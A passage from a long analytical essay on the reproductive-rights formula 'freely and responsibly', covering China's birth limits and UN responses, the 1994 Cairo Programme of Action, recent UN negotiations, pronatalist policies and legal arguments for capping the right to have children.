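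The government also maintained that the programme was voluntary. In the CEDAW Committee's record for 1 February 1999, China's representative said that the policy's success "depended upon the voluntary cooperation of the population". This claim is hard to reconcile with a legal duty and a fee for neglecting it. In the white paper, the government admitted to "a gap" between some couples' desire for children and the policy's demands.

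### The UN's reply

In its response, *Concluding Observations* (1999), the CEDAW Committee accepted that population growth was "a genuine and severe problem" and welcomed the government's opposition to coercion. It criticised local officials' conduct and asked China to promote "the principle of reproductive choice", but it did not ask it to give up the limit. The Center for Reproductive Rights (2006) went further in a letter to the committee, arguing that the 2001 law had harmed women's health and autonomy by giving the one-child policy the force of law.

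In 2014 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors a covenant that China ratified in 2001, objected to the limit itself. It was concerned that people still could not "freely decide on the number of children they have", and recommended that China revise its policies so that everyone could decide "freely and responsibly". Women who broke the policy faced fines and the loss of paid maternity leave, and the UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women asked China to consider removing these sanctions in its *Concluding observations on the combined seventh and eighth periodic reports of China* (2014).

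When China announced in October 2015 that every couple could have two children, UNFPA's executive director, Osotimehin (2015), hoped that the change would "lead to the fulfillment" of the right to decide freely and responsibly. That implies that China had not yet fulfilled it. The state newspaper China Daily nevertheless presented his statement as praise in *UN official lauds childbirth policy* (Shan, 2015).

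The UN's criticism therefore became stronger as the policy became milder, perhaps because fear of population growth had faded and the committees had less reason to make allowances.

### Who reads the 1974 sentence better?

None of these UN bodies explained what "responsibly" requires, but the Chinese government quoted in full the 1974 sentence that does. The government was right that the sentence mentions the community, and a state can surely remind couples of that.

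But the white paper's paraphrase of this sentence adds the words "must", "duties" and "state". In the 1974 text, the responsibility of couples "takes into account" their children's needs and their responsibilities towards the community, whereas in the white paper couples "must take into account their responsibilities and duties to the state and community".

The white paper also quotes selectively. It includes the Bucharest Plan's statement that individual behaviour and the needs of society "should be reconciled", but omits paragraph 29, under which countries should respect the right "regardless of their over-all demographic goals". It uses the line in the 1984 recommendations about rights implying responsibilities, but leaves out the one about people assuming those responsibilities "freely and without coercion".

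A quota would be hard to derive from the sentence in any case, because people who take several things into account must be able to reach different conclusions. Suppose a couple in Beijing thought their daughter needed a sibling and weighed this against the crowding of the city. If the state had already limited them to one child, their weighing would make no difference. The UN committees therefore have the better reading on quotas.

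The fee is harder to judge, because the Bucharest Plan allowed disincentives that did not violate human rights, and a small charge might have qualified. But a charge of two years' income, together with a penalty at work, leaves most families little choice.

### Coercion and the sex ratio

Chinese law forbade the worst methods of enforcing birth limits. Article 4 of the 2001 law bars officials from infringing citizens' legitimate rights and interests, and Article 39 makes them liable if they do. But China Daily's *The National Family Planning Program of China 1995-2000* (2010) shows that the government held leading officials at every level personally responsible for family planning work, so, like officials in India, they had a reason to pressure people who resisted. During a campaign in 1983, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, and nobody knows how many were willing.

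In 1999 the CEDAW Committee noted "consistent reports" of forced sterilisations and abortions, arbitrary detention and house demolitions. *China to end decades-old 1-child policy, allow 2 children* (2015), a news report, adds that some rural families lost their pigs and chickens and that officials threatened teachers with dismissal. In 2012 officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to abort a seven-month pregnancy after her family failed to pay a 40,000 yuan fee. The local government later apologised.

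*China to CEDAW* (Shalev 2001) describes the information on violations as largely anecdotal because China restricted the press and freedom of association. This makes it impossible to estimate the number of violations, but it doesn't suggest the number was small, since the same restrictions would have hidden many cases.

The most recent reports concern Xinjiang, in the north-west. In its *Concluding observations on the third periodic report of China* (2023), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights noted an "unusual and stark difference" between mainly Uighur areas and the rest of China in birth rates, sterilisations and the fitting of intrauterine devices. The committee linked this to reports of forced abortion and sterilisation, which China denies. The women's committee also called on China to end such practices, according to ISHR (2023), a human rights organisation. If the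 reports are accurate, the authorities were preventing births in Xinjiang while encouraging them elsewhere.

The limits also changed the ratio of boys to girls at birth. Without interference, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. China had about 117 at its 2000 census, 121 in 2004 and 111 in 2020. Rural parents depended on sons in old age, so a couple allowed only one or two births had a strong reason to abort a girl. The 2001 law banned sex-selective abortion. In 1999 the women's committee called the imbalance "an unintended consequence of the population policy", owing to the preference for sons.

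The policy cannot be the only cause, because South Korea's sex ratio at birth reached about 116 boys per 100 girls in 1990 without any legal limit on births. In 2023, China's delegation described repeated campaigns against sex-selective abortion (UN Geneva, 2023), but the CEDAW Committee's *Concluding observations* (2023) still found a belief that a man has a "duty" to give his parents a male heir.

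Other girls were born but never registered. The women's committee warned in 1999 that "out-of-plan" children might not be entitled to schooling or health care because officially they did not exist. Excluding them is very hard to defend on the child-first reading. Under the 1974 sentence, parents should consider the needs of their living children, and the state made those needs harder to meet in order to punish the parents.

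### How many births did the policy prevent?

The State Council Information Office's *China's Population and Development in the 21st Century* (2000) credits family planning with averting over 300 million births. That figure may come from a calculation like the one in the 1995 white paper, which estimates that China would have had more than 1.5 billion people, instead of 1.2 billion, if the birth rate had stayed at its early-1970s level. This comparison assumes that nothing else would have lowered the birth rate over those twenty years, but the same white paper also credits economic growth, education and public health with lowering it.

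The timing is also a problem for the claim. China's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2 in 1994, but it had already reached about 2.7 by 1979, so around four-fifths of the fall came before the one-child limits. That earlier fall happened during a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. The campaign was not wholly voluntary either, so the timing doesn't show that pressure had no effect. But Thailand's rate fell from about 5.6 to about 2 over the same period with a voluntary programme.

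Even a small reduction in fertility prevents a great many births in a country of a billion people, and the very low fertility rate in Chinese cities suggests that the limits did keep some couples from having as many children as they wanted. Still, 300 million is much too high an estimate of the births that the one-child limits had prevented by 2000.

### From fees to subsidies

In 2000 the government expected the population to peak at 1.6 billion in the middle of the century. It passed the 2001 law although fertility was already below the level needed to replace each generation. The population peaked at about 1.41 billion and has been shrinking since 2022. By the time the government saw its mistake, many of the couples who had obeyed were too old to have another child.

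China eased its birth limits slowly. In November 2013 the Party allowed couples a second child if one parent was an only child. According to the CECC, a senior official insisted that this was "not the same as relaxing population planning work", and experts expected one to three million extra births a year. Fewer couples than expected applied for permits.

Two years later the legislature extended the permission to everyone, effective 1 January 2016 (China Justice Observer, *Population and Family Planning Law of China (2015)*). *Here's why China is changing its one-child policy* (Epatko, 2015) attributes the change to a shrinking workforce and worries about who would care for the old. On the National Health Commission's *Family Planning* page, one scholar predicted 2.5 million more births a year and 75 billion yuan of extra consumption. Instead, births fell every year from 2017 to 2023.

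In August 2021 the legislature raised the limit to three children and abolished the social maintenance fee, under the National People's Congress' *Population and Family Planning Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). By then the government was trying to raise the birth rate, and since 2025 it has paid parents. Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026) lists a tax-free subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three and a free final year of kindergarten. Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026) puts this year's spending on the subsidy at about 110 billion yuan and reports that 28 regions have moved to make hospital births free. A law on childcare services is before the legislature, according to Global Times' *China announces new support measures for childbirth and child-rearing* (2026).

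The subsidy comes to 10,800 yuan per child over three years. The fee that the Shenzhen couple faced in 2014 would cover the subsidy for almost 25 children. Births rose in 2024 but fell in 2025 to about 7.9 million, less than half the number in 2016.

### Pressure in the other direction

None of these changes removed Article 17, so Chinese citizens still have a duty to practise family planning according to law. But the current five-year plan aims to stabilise the number of newborns and create a "birth-friendly society". The government argued in 1995 that rights come with duties, and by that argument it could make having two children a duty if it showed that society now needs more births. So far it has mostly offered money and services, and it does not fine people for having no children.

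Romania went much further. In 1966 its government banned most abortions to raise the birth rate, and it also taxed childless people over 25. The ban was in force when governments met in Romania's capital and wrote the 1974 sentence. Thousands of women died after illegal abortions before the regime fell in 1989.

The formula protects couples from pressure to have more children about as well as it protects them from quotas. A state that must respect couples' choices "regardless" of its demographic goals must do so even when it wants more births, and the 1975 wording explicitly includes a decision to have no children. The Center for Reproductive Rights, in *China to End One-Child Policy*, objects to any government controlling women's reproductive health "to address demographic concerns", which also applies to a government that wants more births. The reference to the community is again the weak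 point, because an official can cite an ageing country's need for workers as easily as a shortage of grain. The formula protects people from either demand only if responsibility to the community is read as voluntary rather than enforceable.

Subsidies are easier to reconcile with the formula than penalties. In Bucharest, governments recognised that states should create the conditions for couples to have the number of children they want, and cheaper nurseries help with that. But in January 2026 China also ended a long-standing tax exemption for contraceptives, which now carry 13 per cent value-added tax. The tax is small, but it raises the price of preventing a birth, and the 1974 right includes the means to decide.

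## Cairo, 1994: responsibility kept, coercion ruled out

China was one of 179 countries represented at the International Conference on Population and Development, held in Cairo from 5 to 13 September 1994. The governments adopted a Programme of Action in which they declared that coercion "has no part to play" in family planning. They also repeated, with small changes, the Bucharest sentence about children and the community. A year later, China's government relied on that sentence to defend its birth limits.

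The Programme is a non-binding plan for the twenty years after the conference. The United Nations' *Report of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1995) contains the Programme's sixteen chapters and the reservations that delegations made to them.

### Why planners and women's movements could agree

Population planners and feminists had often been opponents. Planners wanted lower birth rates, and some of their programmes had treated women mainly as a means to that end. Abuses in India and China had discredited the harshest methods, and *Keeping Human Rights in Family Planning Policy as Depopulation Fears Mount* (Sellers, 2022) describes Cairo as partly a response to such abuses. C-Fam, though hostile to the result, gives a plausible account of how the two groups came to agree. If women who could get contraceptives without coercion would choose smaller families anyway,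 both groups could support family planning as a means of women's empowerment.

The delegates had figures to support this expectation. They estimated that about 120 million more women would use modern contraception if they had accurate information, affordable services and more support from their partners, families and communities. Meeting that demand would reduce births without anyone setting a quota. The delegates predicted that if countries carried out the Programme, the world's population would stay below the UN's medium projections of 7.5 billion for 2015 and 9.8 billion for 2050. The actual figure for 2015 was about 7.4 billion, which fits the prediction. But birth rates were already falling in 1994, so this is weak evidence that the Programme made a difference.

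Planners could also find their aims in the text, in which governments affirmed that stabilising the world's population early would make a "crucial contribution" to sustainable development, and that slower growth had given many countries more time to deal with poverty. Women's movements could find theirs in Principle 4, which made women's ability "to control their own fertility" a cornerstone of population programmes, together with equality and an end to violence against women.

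The planners were taking the bigger risk. If free choice had failed to lower birth rates, they would have missed their goal, while women would still have had their right. The Programme has no clause that lets a government use force if voluntary methods don't work.

### The formula and its explanation

In Principle 8, which is about health, governments agreed that reproductive health programmes should offer "the widest range of services without any form of coercion". In the next sentence, they repeated that all couples and individuals have the right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have, along with the right to information, education and means that had accompanied it in Bucharest. They did not explain "responsibly" in Principle 8.

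Paragraph 7.3 of the Cairo Programme of Action defines reproductive rights. It bases them on the right to decide "freely and responsibly" on the number, spacing and "timing" of one's children. The addition of timing matters because a government can interfere with it while leaving the number alone, for example by pressing couples to wait until their late twenties. The paragraph also includes a right to make decisions about reproduction "free of discrimination, coercion and violence". It then restates the sentence from Bucharest that "in the exercise of this right", people "should take into account" the needs of their present and future children and their responsibilities to the community.

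The wording is slightly firmer than in the 1974 Bucharest text, which described what responsibility "takes into account". The Cairo sentence uses "should" to address the people deciding. Governments also returned to the children's "needs", which they had replaced with "best interests" in the 1984 Mexico City Declaration.

However, the sentence's position weakens the case for enforcing it. "This right" most naturally refers to the right in the previous sentence, to decide without coercion. A state that forced a couple to act responsibly would be taking away the right they were supposed to exercise responsibly. Governments came close to saying this in 1984, but they also asked for local targets in the same recommendation.

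### Targets, quotas and incentives

In Cairo they turned against such targets. Under paragraph 7.12, a government may still have a demographic goal as part of its development strategy, but it should define its family planning goals by unmet need, not by "targets or quotas" for how many clients each provider must recruit. So a health ministry may forecast the birth rate and count the women who want contraceptives and cannot get them, but it should not tell a clinic to sterilise 200 people by March. The Emergency in India had shown that such quotas can lead to coercion. The delegates also urged governments to monitor family planning services to detect and prevent abuses by managers and staff.

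Paragraph 7.12 gives a practical reason for ruling out coercion. The delegates thought that programmes in a variety of settings had shown that informed people everywhere "can and will act responsibly", considering their families and communities as well as themselves. In its 1995 white paper, by contrast, China's government expected couples with too much freedom to make everyone poorer. The delegates' claim that everyone with the facts and the means will choose responsibly is too strong, but a voluntary policy only requires it to be true of most people.

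The delegates also observed that most government schemes to lower or raise fertility through incentives and disincentives had had "only marginal impact" and had sometimes backfired. This is a good reason to avoid small payments and penalties, but a weaker argument against severe coercion, which probably did prevent some births in Chinese cities. The case against forced sterilisation has to be that it violates people's rights even when it prevents births.

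In Principle 3 of the Cairo Programme of Action, governments agreed that a country may not use its "lack of development" to justify curtailing internationally recognised human rights. Indira Gandhi and the Chinese government had both defended pressure on parents by pointing to national poverty, a defence that Principle 3 rules out.

The Programme is more lenient about incentives. Paragraph 7.22 encourages governments to focus "most of their efforts" on education and voluntary measures rather than on incentives and disincentives, which leaves room for some of both. A modest tax allowance for small families, or for large ones, would probably be acceptable. A large payment to a destitute woman who agrees to sterilisation might amount to coercion, but the Programme does not specify when an incentive becomes coercive.

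### How a government can promote responsibility without force

Couples therefore still have a duty to consider their children and the community, but a government may not force them to fulfil it. Under paragraph 7.3, promoting the "responsible exercise" of reproductive rights should be the fundamental basis of public programmes in this area. Under the Programme, a government can do this mainly through education, health services and improving the status of women.

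Chapter XI of the United Nations' *International Conference on Population and Development* (1994) covers education. One objective is to encourage "attitudes in favour of responsible behaviour", and the suggested methods range from school lessons to radio and television soap operas. The delegates also set limits on persuasion. Counselling should be free from coercion, and audiences should be told when a drama is being used to promote a particular lifestyle and who the sponsor is.

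Governments agreed to help people "take responsibility for their own reproductive health" by removing unnecessary legal, medical and regulatory barriers. A woman who has decided that she can care for only two children cannot act on that decision if the nearest clinic has no contraceptives, so the government has to fix this before she can be responsible. The delegates wanted every country to provide universal access to family planning by 2015.

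Improving women's status involves schooling, paid work, property rights and a say in politics. Men should also share domestic work and child-rearing more equally. These changes help women act responsibly, because a woman who depends entirely on her husband may have to accept his decision about another child, even if she is the one considering whether they can feed it.

None of this guarantees a birth rate that suits the community. Suppose a couple know the facts, have contraceptives, treat each other as equals and want seven children. The government can keep talking to them, but under the Programme the decision is theirs.

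### "Any new international human rights"

Governments declared in paragraph 1.15 that the conference "does not create any new international human rights" and only applies existing standards to population programmes. Paragraph 7.3 defines reproductive rights as including rights that national laws and international documents already recognise. The Programme's legal weight therefore depends on those other sources, such as the women's convention, which had contained the formula since 1979. The Programme is good evidence of what governments took the formula to mean in 1994, but it was not legally binding.

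The United Nations report printed statements from 23 delegations, most of them about abortion, religious law or the definition of the family. Guatemala entered a reservation on the whole chapter on reproductive rights, arguing that the conference had no mandate for the "creation or formulation of rights".

The word "individuals" drew the most objections of any part of the formula. Afghanistan, El Salvador, Libya, Guatemala and Iran entered reservations about it. Egypt had asked the conference to delete it, while admitting that governments had accepted the word in 1974 and 1984. Jordan announced that it would interpret "individuals" as "a married couple". The Holy See took "couples and individuals" to mean married couples and the individual man and woman who make up the couple. The Holy See's interpretation may still give a wife a right of her own, which is hard to find in Jordan's, but neither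 interpretation gives an unmarried woman any right.

In the printed statements, no delegation objects to "responsibly" in the formula. Peru understood responsible parenthood as "nothing more than" the right of parents to choose "freely and voluntarily" how many children to have and when. This is the strongest voluntary reading, since it leaves "responsibly" with almost no meaning beyond "freely". The Holy See, which had stayed out of the consensus in Bucharest and Mexico City, joined part of it this time and praised the Programme's rejection of coercion. China's delegate also commented on the chapter that contains Principle 8, but the comment is not among the printed statements, so the lack of recorded objections does not prove that all governments understood the word as Peru did.

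### Should the word have stayed?

Feminist critics of population control, such as Betsy Hartmann, had long argued that planners valued women's choices mainly when those choices led to fewer births. Anyone who shares that suspicion has reason to distrust the word "responsibly", because an official who dislikes a woman's choice can tell her that she has the right to decide responsibly and has failed to do so. Jonathan Lieberson's complaint that the formula is vague applies here too. The danger was real, since within a year the Chinese white paper cited the Cairo text in defence of a legal limit.

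The best reply to the white paper is that its argument works only if one ignores the sentences around "responsibly". An official who reads all of paragraph 7.3 has to explain how a penalty is compatible with decisions "free of discrimination, coercion and violence". Some feminist networks also still support the Programme. In their *Joint statement on the 58th session* (2025), DAWN and two Asian and Pacific organisations urged all governments to recommit to implementing it in full. They were defending the whole text and did not discuss "responsibly", but they evidently don't regard the Programme as a trap for women.

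This reply does not cover milder pressure. A nurse who lectures a poor mother about irresponsibility hasn't coerced her, and could claim to be promoting the responsible exercise of rights. Deleting "responsibly" would make that lecture a little harder to justify, but it would also remove the formula's only reminder that a child will have needs of her own, and the women's convention would still contain the word. Governments would also have to renegotiate the sentence, and recent UN meetings suggest that supporters of reproductive rights could lose much more than this word.

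### Did responsibility lapse?

In an essay published by The Overpopulation Project, Wahren makes the opposite complaint. He accepts that the Cairo documents kept the words "freely and responsibly", but believes that procreation afterwards became "a right divorced from responsibility". The Overpopulation Project had made a related argument in an earlier post.

Wahren's explanation is partly about government ministries. Economists with no interest in women's health had supported "family planning" because they understood planning and knew that more people would need more schools, hospitals and jobs. When "sexual and reproductive health" replaced it as the main concept, the subject passed to health ministers, who have little influence in most cabinets. He blames the change for slower or stalled fertility declines in poorer countries, and argues that a supposed right to have many children now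 prevails over those children's rights to food and a decent life.

His point about ministries concerns governments neglecting family planning, not parents neglecting their duties. If a finance minister cuts the budget for contraceptives and births rise as a result, the couples have not become less responsible. Other causes could also explain the stalls. In 2019 the demographers Endale Kebede, Anne Goujon and Wolfgang Lutz traced part of the stall in several African countries to disruptions in girls' schooling that happened well before Cairo.

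Wahren's description of parents claiming a right to many children also fits the evidence badly. *The "real fertility crisis"?* (Nater 2025), written for a group that also worries about population growth, notes that around half of all pregnancies are unintended and that too many women have no say over what happens to their bodies. Many large families therefore do not result from anyone exercising a right. The Programme recommends better services, which would help those women and their children.

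Wahren is right, though, that people often quote the formula without the sentence that explains it, and Principle 8 makes that easy to do. Someone who reads only Principle 8 would not learn that the responsibility has anything to do with children's needs.

### The governments that object

According to the United Nations, the Commission on Population and Development, the UN body that reviews progress on the Programme, adopted a declaration in April 2024 for the Programme's thirtieth anniversary. A year later it could not agree on a text about health, and the Dutch chair withdrew her draft, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Session, Commission on Population and Development Fails to Adopt Text* (2025). Djibouti, Nigeria and the Holy See objected to terms such as "reproductive rights". Burundi insisted that sexual and reproductive rights must not include a right to abortion. Iran,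 Cameroon, Belarus and Russia would not accept a text that did not mention the role of the family.

C-Fam's *Europeans Furious the US has Blocked New UN Document* attributes the failure to the United States, which had objected to "gender ideology". The UN account suggests that the United States was less responsible than this implies. The US did reject the 2030 Agenda, the UN's general plan for development, but it did not present itself as an opponent of the Cairo conference. In its statement, the United States (2025) praised the conference's "enduring principle" that countries want women to go "safely through pregnancy and childbirth". That phrase comes from a sentence in paragraph 7.2 of the Programme that also affirms a right of access to family planning.

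The objecting governments have a reasonable point about abortion. C-Fam reports that France's delegate described sexual and reproductive health language as including a right to abortion, which governments did not agree to in Cairo. They declared that no one should promote abortion as a method of family planning, and they left its legality to national law. The objecting governments have grounds to be wary of the text if their opponents claim it contains more than it does.

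None of the objections in the UN account was to "freely and responsibly", so they are not a reason to reject the formula. A government could oppose abortion, support marriage and still leave couples to decide how many children to have, as Peru undertook to do in 1994. But paragraph 7.3 bases reproductive rights on the formula, so if delegates drop the term "reproductive rights" from new texts, they may also drop the protection against coercion, whether or not they mean to.

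The Commission failed again in April 2026. The *EU Statement* (2026) regretted that governments could not reaffirm their commitment to reproductive rights, and ACT Alliance (2026), a coalition of churches and aid groups, blamed a "highly polarised environment". SheDecides' *What can we agree on for a sustainable development?* reports that delegates also disagreed about technology transfer, intellectual property and the right to development. It adds that Lebanon opened the week with a statement on behalf of 57 countries, linking the session's theme to reproductive rights.

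Other UN bodies were still adopting texts on the subject in 2026. In March, the US cast the only vote against a women's rights document (Cullinan, 2026, *Only US Votes Against Women’s Rights Document At UN Commission*). In August, *UN Human Rights Council Recognises Reproductive Violence as a Distinct Form* (THISDAYLIVE, 2026) reported that the council had recognised such violence as a distinct form of gender-based violence. In October, PMNCH (2026), a maternal and child health partnership, noted that a UN declaration on pandemics also recognised the importance of sexual and reproductive health. The Commission's two failures therefore show that a few determined governments can stop a body that works by consensus from restating the Cairo agreement, not that most governments have abandoned it.

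### The formula when governments want more births

According to Sellers, by 2021 more than 90 countries and territories had fertility below about 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable. Many governments responded with parental leave, childcare subsidies or cash. Some made it harder to avoid having children. In 2021 Iran banned public health providers from offering free contraceptives or voluntary sterilisation, and some local governments in China restricted vasectomies.

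The delegates in Cairo mentioned schemes to raise fertility as well as to lower it, and their objection to coercion covers both. Iran's law is hard to reconcile with a right to the "means" to decide, particularly for poor women, who cannot easily buy what the state used to provide. Iran's 1994 reservation does not excuse the law, because it was about sex outside marriage and the law also affects married couples.

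The UN Population Fund, UNFPA, now uses the formula against governments that want more births. Its *State of world population 2025* (2025) criticised the "drastic measures" that some of these governments were taking, and argued that the goal should not be "to engineer fertility rates" but to inform people and equip them to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when. UNFPA's head at the time, Natalia Kanem, described the problem as "a crisis of reproductive agency", according to MyJoyOnline (2025). In 1968, by contrast, population campaigners promoted the right to decide because they expected it to lower birth rates. UNFPA keeps the word "responsibly", but what counts as responsible no longer depends on whether a country needs more or fewer people.

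C-Fam criticized the report for offering UNFPA's usual answer to low birth rates, including contraception and abortion. Nater criticized it from the other direction, arguing that talk of a fertility crisis obscured the more serious problem of unintended pregnancy. Her disagreement with UNFPA is smaller than it looks, because a woman with an unwanted fifth child and a woman who cannot afford the second child she wants both lack control over the size of their families.

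The evidence for the second kind of case is fairly strong. UNFPA (2025) reported, from a survey in 14 countries, that one in five people expect not to have the number of children they want. In July 2026 the agency published a much larger survey of over 108,000 adults aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. DevelopmentAid's *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams* (2026) says the survey found that money and housing hold young people back more than any rejection of family life does. The survey covered only people with internet access, so it probably missed many of the women Nater has in mind.

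A couple who put off having a child because they cannot afford a big enough home are considering the needs of a future child, as they should under paragraph 7.3. Under the Programme, their government can offer them cheaper housing, but it cannot call their decision irresponsible just because it wants more births.

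## Legal arguments that the right covers only a limited number of children

Governments that limited births usually defended the limits as a response to an emergency in which there were too many people and too little food or land. That defence becomes much weaker when fertility falls, as it has in India and China. A few lawyers and philosophers have made an argument that doesn't depend on an emergency. They think the right to have children only ever covered a small number of them, so someone who has a sixth child is not exercising that right.

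### A right with a limit built in

In *Rethinking the procreative right*, the American lawyer Carter Dillard (2007) finds that the authorities lawyers cite for a broad right to procreate are mostly misread court cases and "blurry statements in non-binding sources of international law". His *Future Children as Property* (2010) discusses the most famous of these cases, *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising certain convicted criminals. Lawyers often cite the case for a general freedom to have children, but the judges objected that the law was arbitrary, since it exempted embezzlers, for example. According to Dillard, later judges rewrote *Skinner* by connecting it to privacy and personal liberty.

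This step of the argument is stronger for the United States than for most countries. The US has not ratified the women's convention, a binding treaty that includes the right to decide on the "number and spacing" of children, but nearly every other government has.

Dillard's second step is to settle what the right covers before asking whether the state may override it. He treats other people's rights as "inherent limitations on the scope" of the right. Similarly, free speech never included a right to defraud people, so a law against fraud doesn't override free speech in an emergency. Those he calls voluntarists deny that the state has any legitimate interest in individual births. Regulationists grant a broad right but want to override it to prevent a disaster. They then have to prove that the disaster is close, so lawyers end up debating how many people the earth can feed.

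He uses John Locke's theory of natural rights to decide what is left. In that theory, people's freedoms come with duties to others, including their own children. He concludes that the right is "satiable and narrow". A good is satiable if a person can have enough of it, such as relief from hunger.

The wording of the older right seems to support a limit, though only weakly. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration gives people a right to *found* a family, and one normally founds something only once. A couple found a family with their first child, and later children enlarge it. Dillard makes a similar distinction when he describes a person moving from not having "self-replaced" to having done so, which no later birth can repeat. But the drafters of 1948 did not discuss family size, and "founding a family" is also an ordinary way to describe having children.

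### How many children?

Dillard's 2007 article argues that the right always covers "the act of replacing oneself" and may extend to more children, but only to the number that is best for the public. Catholic Exchange's *People of Faith Beware* instead says that he limits the right to one child because no explicit law guarantees it.

The lower figure is most naturally one child per person, or two per couple. But one could also think that a single child continues the lives of both parents, so one is enough. Fair Start Movement's *The Right to Have Children*, a discussion paper from a group that promotes Dillard's ideas, accepts either answer. In *Valuing Having Children* (2010), Dillard argued that the values that could support the right, such as continuing a genetic line, are satisfied "when one has a child". Catholic Exchange's figure therefore fits this later article better than the one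 it was attacking. One child per couple is an odd meaning of "replacing", though, because if every couple stopped there, each generation would be about half the size of the last.

The upper figure depends on circumstances. It might be four or five in an ageing country, and no higher than the lower figure in a very crowded one. But above the lower figure, parents have little more than permission, because a right that extends only as far as the public good gives them no protection from a government that claims to know what the public good is.

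In *One child*, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2016) argues that nobody has a right to more than one child. She compares the right to children with the right to food, which covers basic nourishment but not lobster and champagne. A family with one child is still a family, she argues, and a larger one would do too much harm in a world projected to reach 11.2 billion people by 2100. (The UN has since lowered that forecast by about a billion.) In an earlier post, *Featured Philosop-her*, Conly (2015) based even the claim to one child on equality. People can live well without children, she argued, but no group has a better claim than another to have them. These moral arguments could justify changing the law, but they don't show that the legal right already stops at one child.

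### The interests of a child not yet conceived

In *Rethinking the Right to Procreate* (2012), the Zambian law professor Mulela Margaret Munalula makes the clearest argument for a limit based on the child's interests. She argues that people deciding whether to conceive should give priority to the best interests of the child they would have, and that "there is no right to irresponsible procreation". She was writing about African conditions. Zambia's population had tripled in the 44 years after independence, and 64 per cent of its people lived on less than $1.25 a day.

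Munalula's difficulty was how to put this into law. She first considered giving rights to the potential child, who might later sue over having been born into deprivation. But a court would then have to compare the child's life with never having existed. She also considered an old common-law rule that treats a child in the womb as already born when this benefits the child, for example by letting the child inherit. But that rule applies only after conception. She concluded that it is "legal nonsense" to give an entitlement to someone who might never exist.

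Munalula therefore places a duty on the parents. They will owe their child food, shelter and care from birth, so they should make sure beforehand that they can provide them. This is sensible, but it does not fully explain who is wronged if they can't. A child born into poverty usually could not have had a better start by being born later, because the parents would then have had a different child. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Munalula avoids it by borrowing an argument from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen about the costs to people who already exist, including the child's siblings, taxpayers, and relatives whom customary law obliges to help with things like school fees. This makes the responsibility partly one towards the community.

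The child's interests do not directly determine a number either. They have some bearing on it because, as Dillard points out, parents must divide their money, time and affection among their children. But a rich couple might manage ten very well, while a poor couple might struggle with one. Munalula worried that her argument would discriminate against the poor, so she proposed a compromise in which everyone would have a right to "no more than a limited number of children", whatever their income, and the state and society would support the children of the very poor. She did not specify the number, though Zambia's population policy aimed for no more than two.

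Munalula admits that many African states provide little social security, and argues that this makes responsible procreation even more important. One could also conclude that a state that hasn't met its own obligation to support poor people has no right to insist that they limit how many children they have.

Dillard (2010), in *Prospective Parents and the Children's Rights Convention*, looks to binding law and asks whether the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to make people more aware of their duties to children they may have. The convention defines a child as a human being under eighteen, which is hard to apply to someone not yet conceived. Under this treaty, a state could teach teenagers about parental duties, but a maximum number of children would need much clearer wording.

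### What the texts allow

The word "spacing" is awkward for anyone who puts the limit at one child per couple, because those couples would have nothing to space. In the 1968 debate on the wording, Chile's delegate thought the word was unnecessary because a right to decide the number of children already implied it. According to the UN General Assembly record, Britain's Lady Gaitskell called his views "entirely masculine" and said that spacing was very important to women. Both were evidently thinking of parents with several children.

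The explanation that governments added in 1974 is an even bigger problem for the argument that the first child uses up the right. It describes people who exercise the right as taking into account the needs of their "living and future children", so the governments must have assumed that someone who already has children can still exercise it.

A limit of two or three children fits these words more easily, since a couple could still choose any number up to the limit. But it conflicts with "freely" and with the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Social Progress and Development* (1969), which gives parents an "exclusive right" to determine the number. A supporter of a limit could reply that "exclusive" specifies only who decides, not how many children they may choose. But if a legislature sets the maximum, the parents are not the only ones determining the number.

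In a 1967 statement, UN Secretary-General U Thant drew a similar conclusion from Article 16, arguing that any decision about family size "must irrevocably rest with the family itself" (quoted in Meijers 2020, *The Value in Procreation*).

The treaty bodies also read the right broadly. In 1990, the UN Human Rights Committee objected to compulsory family planning policies while explaining the right to found a family. Such policies rarely forbid a first child, so the committee would have had little reason to mention them there if the right covered only that child. Dillard could answer that the ban on compulsion comes from other parts of the Covenant, such as its article against arbitrary interference with the family. That answer doesn't work against the women's committee, whose General Recommendation 21 rejects government limits on the decision to have children.

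Neither the committees' interpretations nor the 1969 Declaration is binding. But Dillard needs texts that support a narrow right, and he has little beyond the word "found". His argument is much better as a proposal to change the law than as a description of current law. In 2007 he also cited China as a major country that rejected an unlimited right. China still has a legal limit, though it now encourages births.

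### Would a limit permit enforcement?

Even if governments changed the texts to limit the right to two children, they still could not sterilise a mother of two against her will, because her right to refuse an operation does not depend on how many children she has. Conly accepts this even though she wants a one-child limit. She compares it to trespassing, where a man has no right to cross your field but you may not shoot him to stop him. Earl (2021), in *Against Procreative Moral Rights*, denies that there is any distinctive moral right to procreate, but still assumes that people have rights to bodily autonomy and privacy. Those rights would rule out most of what officials did in India during the Emergency.

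Fines are a harder case because they don't interfere with anyone's body. Conly favours fines or tax penalties large enough to change people's behaviour, and argues that they only discourage people from doing something they have no right to do. If she is right about the limit, a fine would not violate parents' right to have children. But it would take money from the household of the extra child and her siblings. Anyone who wants a limit for the sake of children has a strong reason to oppose that.

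A government could do less damage by withdrawing benefits from people who don't need them. The Fair Start Movement paper suggests ending American child tax credits after the first child for families earning over $100,000. The savings would pay for family planning and early childhood programmes for families in need.

Dillard prefers "soft law", such as a court order that tells parents not to have more children but carries no penalty. In one case he describes, a New York family court ordered parents with four children in foster care not to have another until they regained custody. An appeals court found that the judge had no authority to impose this condition, so it did not have to decide whether the order was constitutional, a question on which courts elsewhere in the United States have disagreed. Munalula calls for a "prescriptive legal framework" but describes her own proposal as "self-regulation"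 and does not propose a penalty for having too many children.

Dillard suggests that American judges could apply their strictest test to laws that restrict people who have not yet had enough children to replace themselves, and a milder test to laws that restrict people who have. Even under this narrower right, the government would have to justify restricting a third birth, though the justification could be weaker than for a first.

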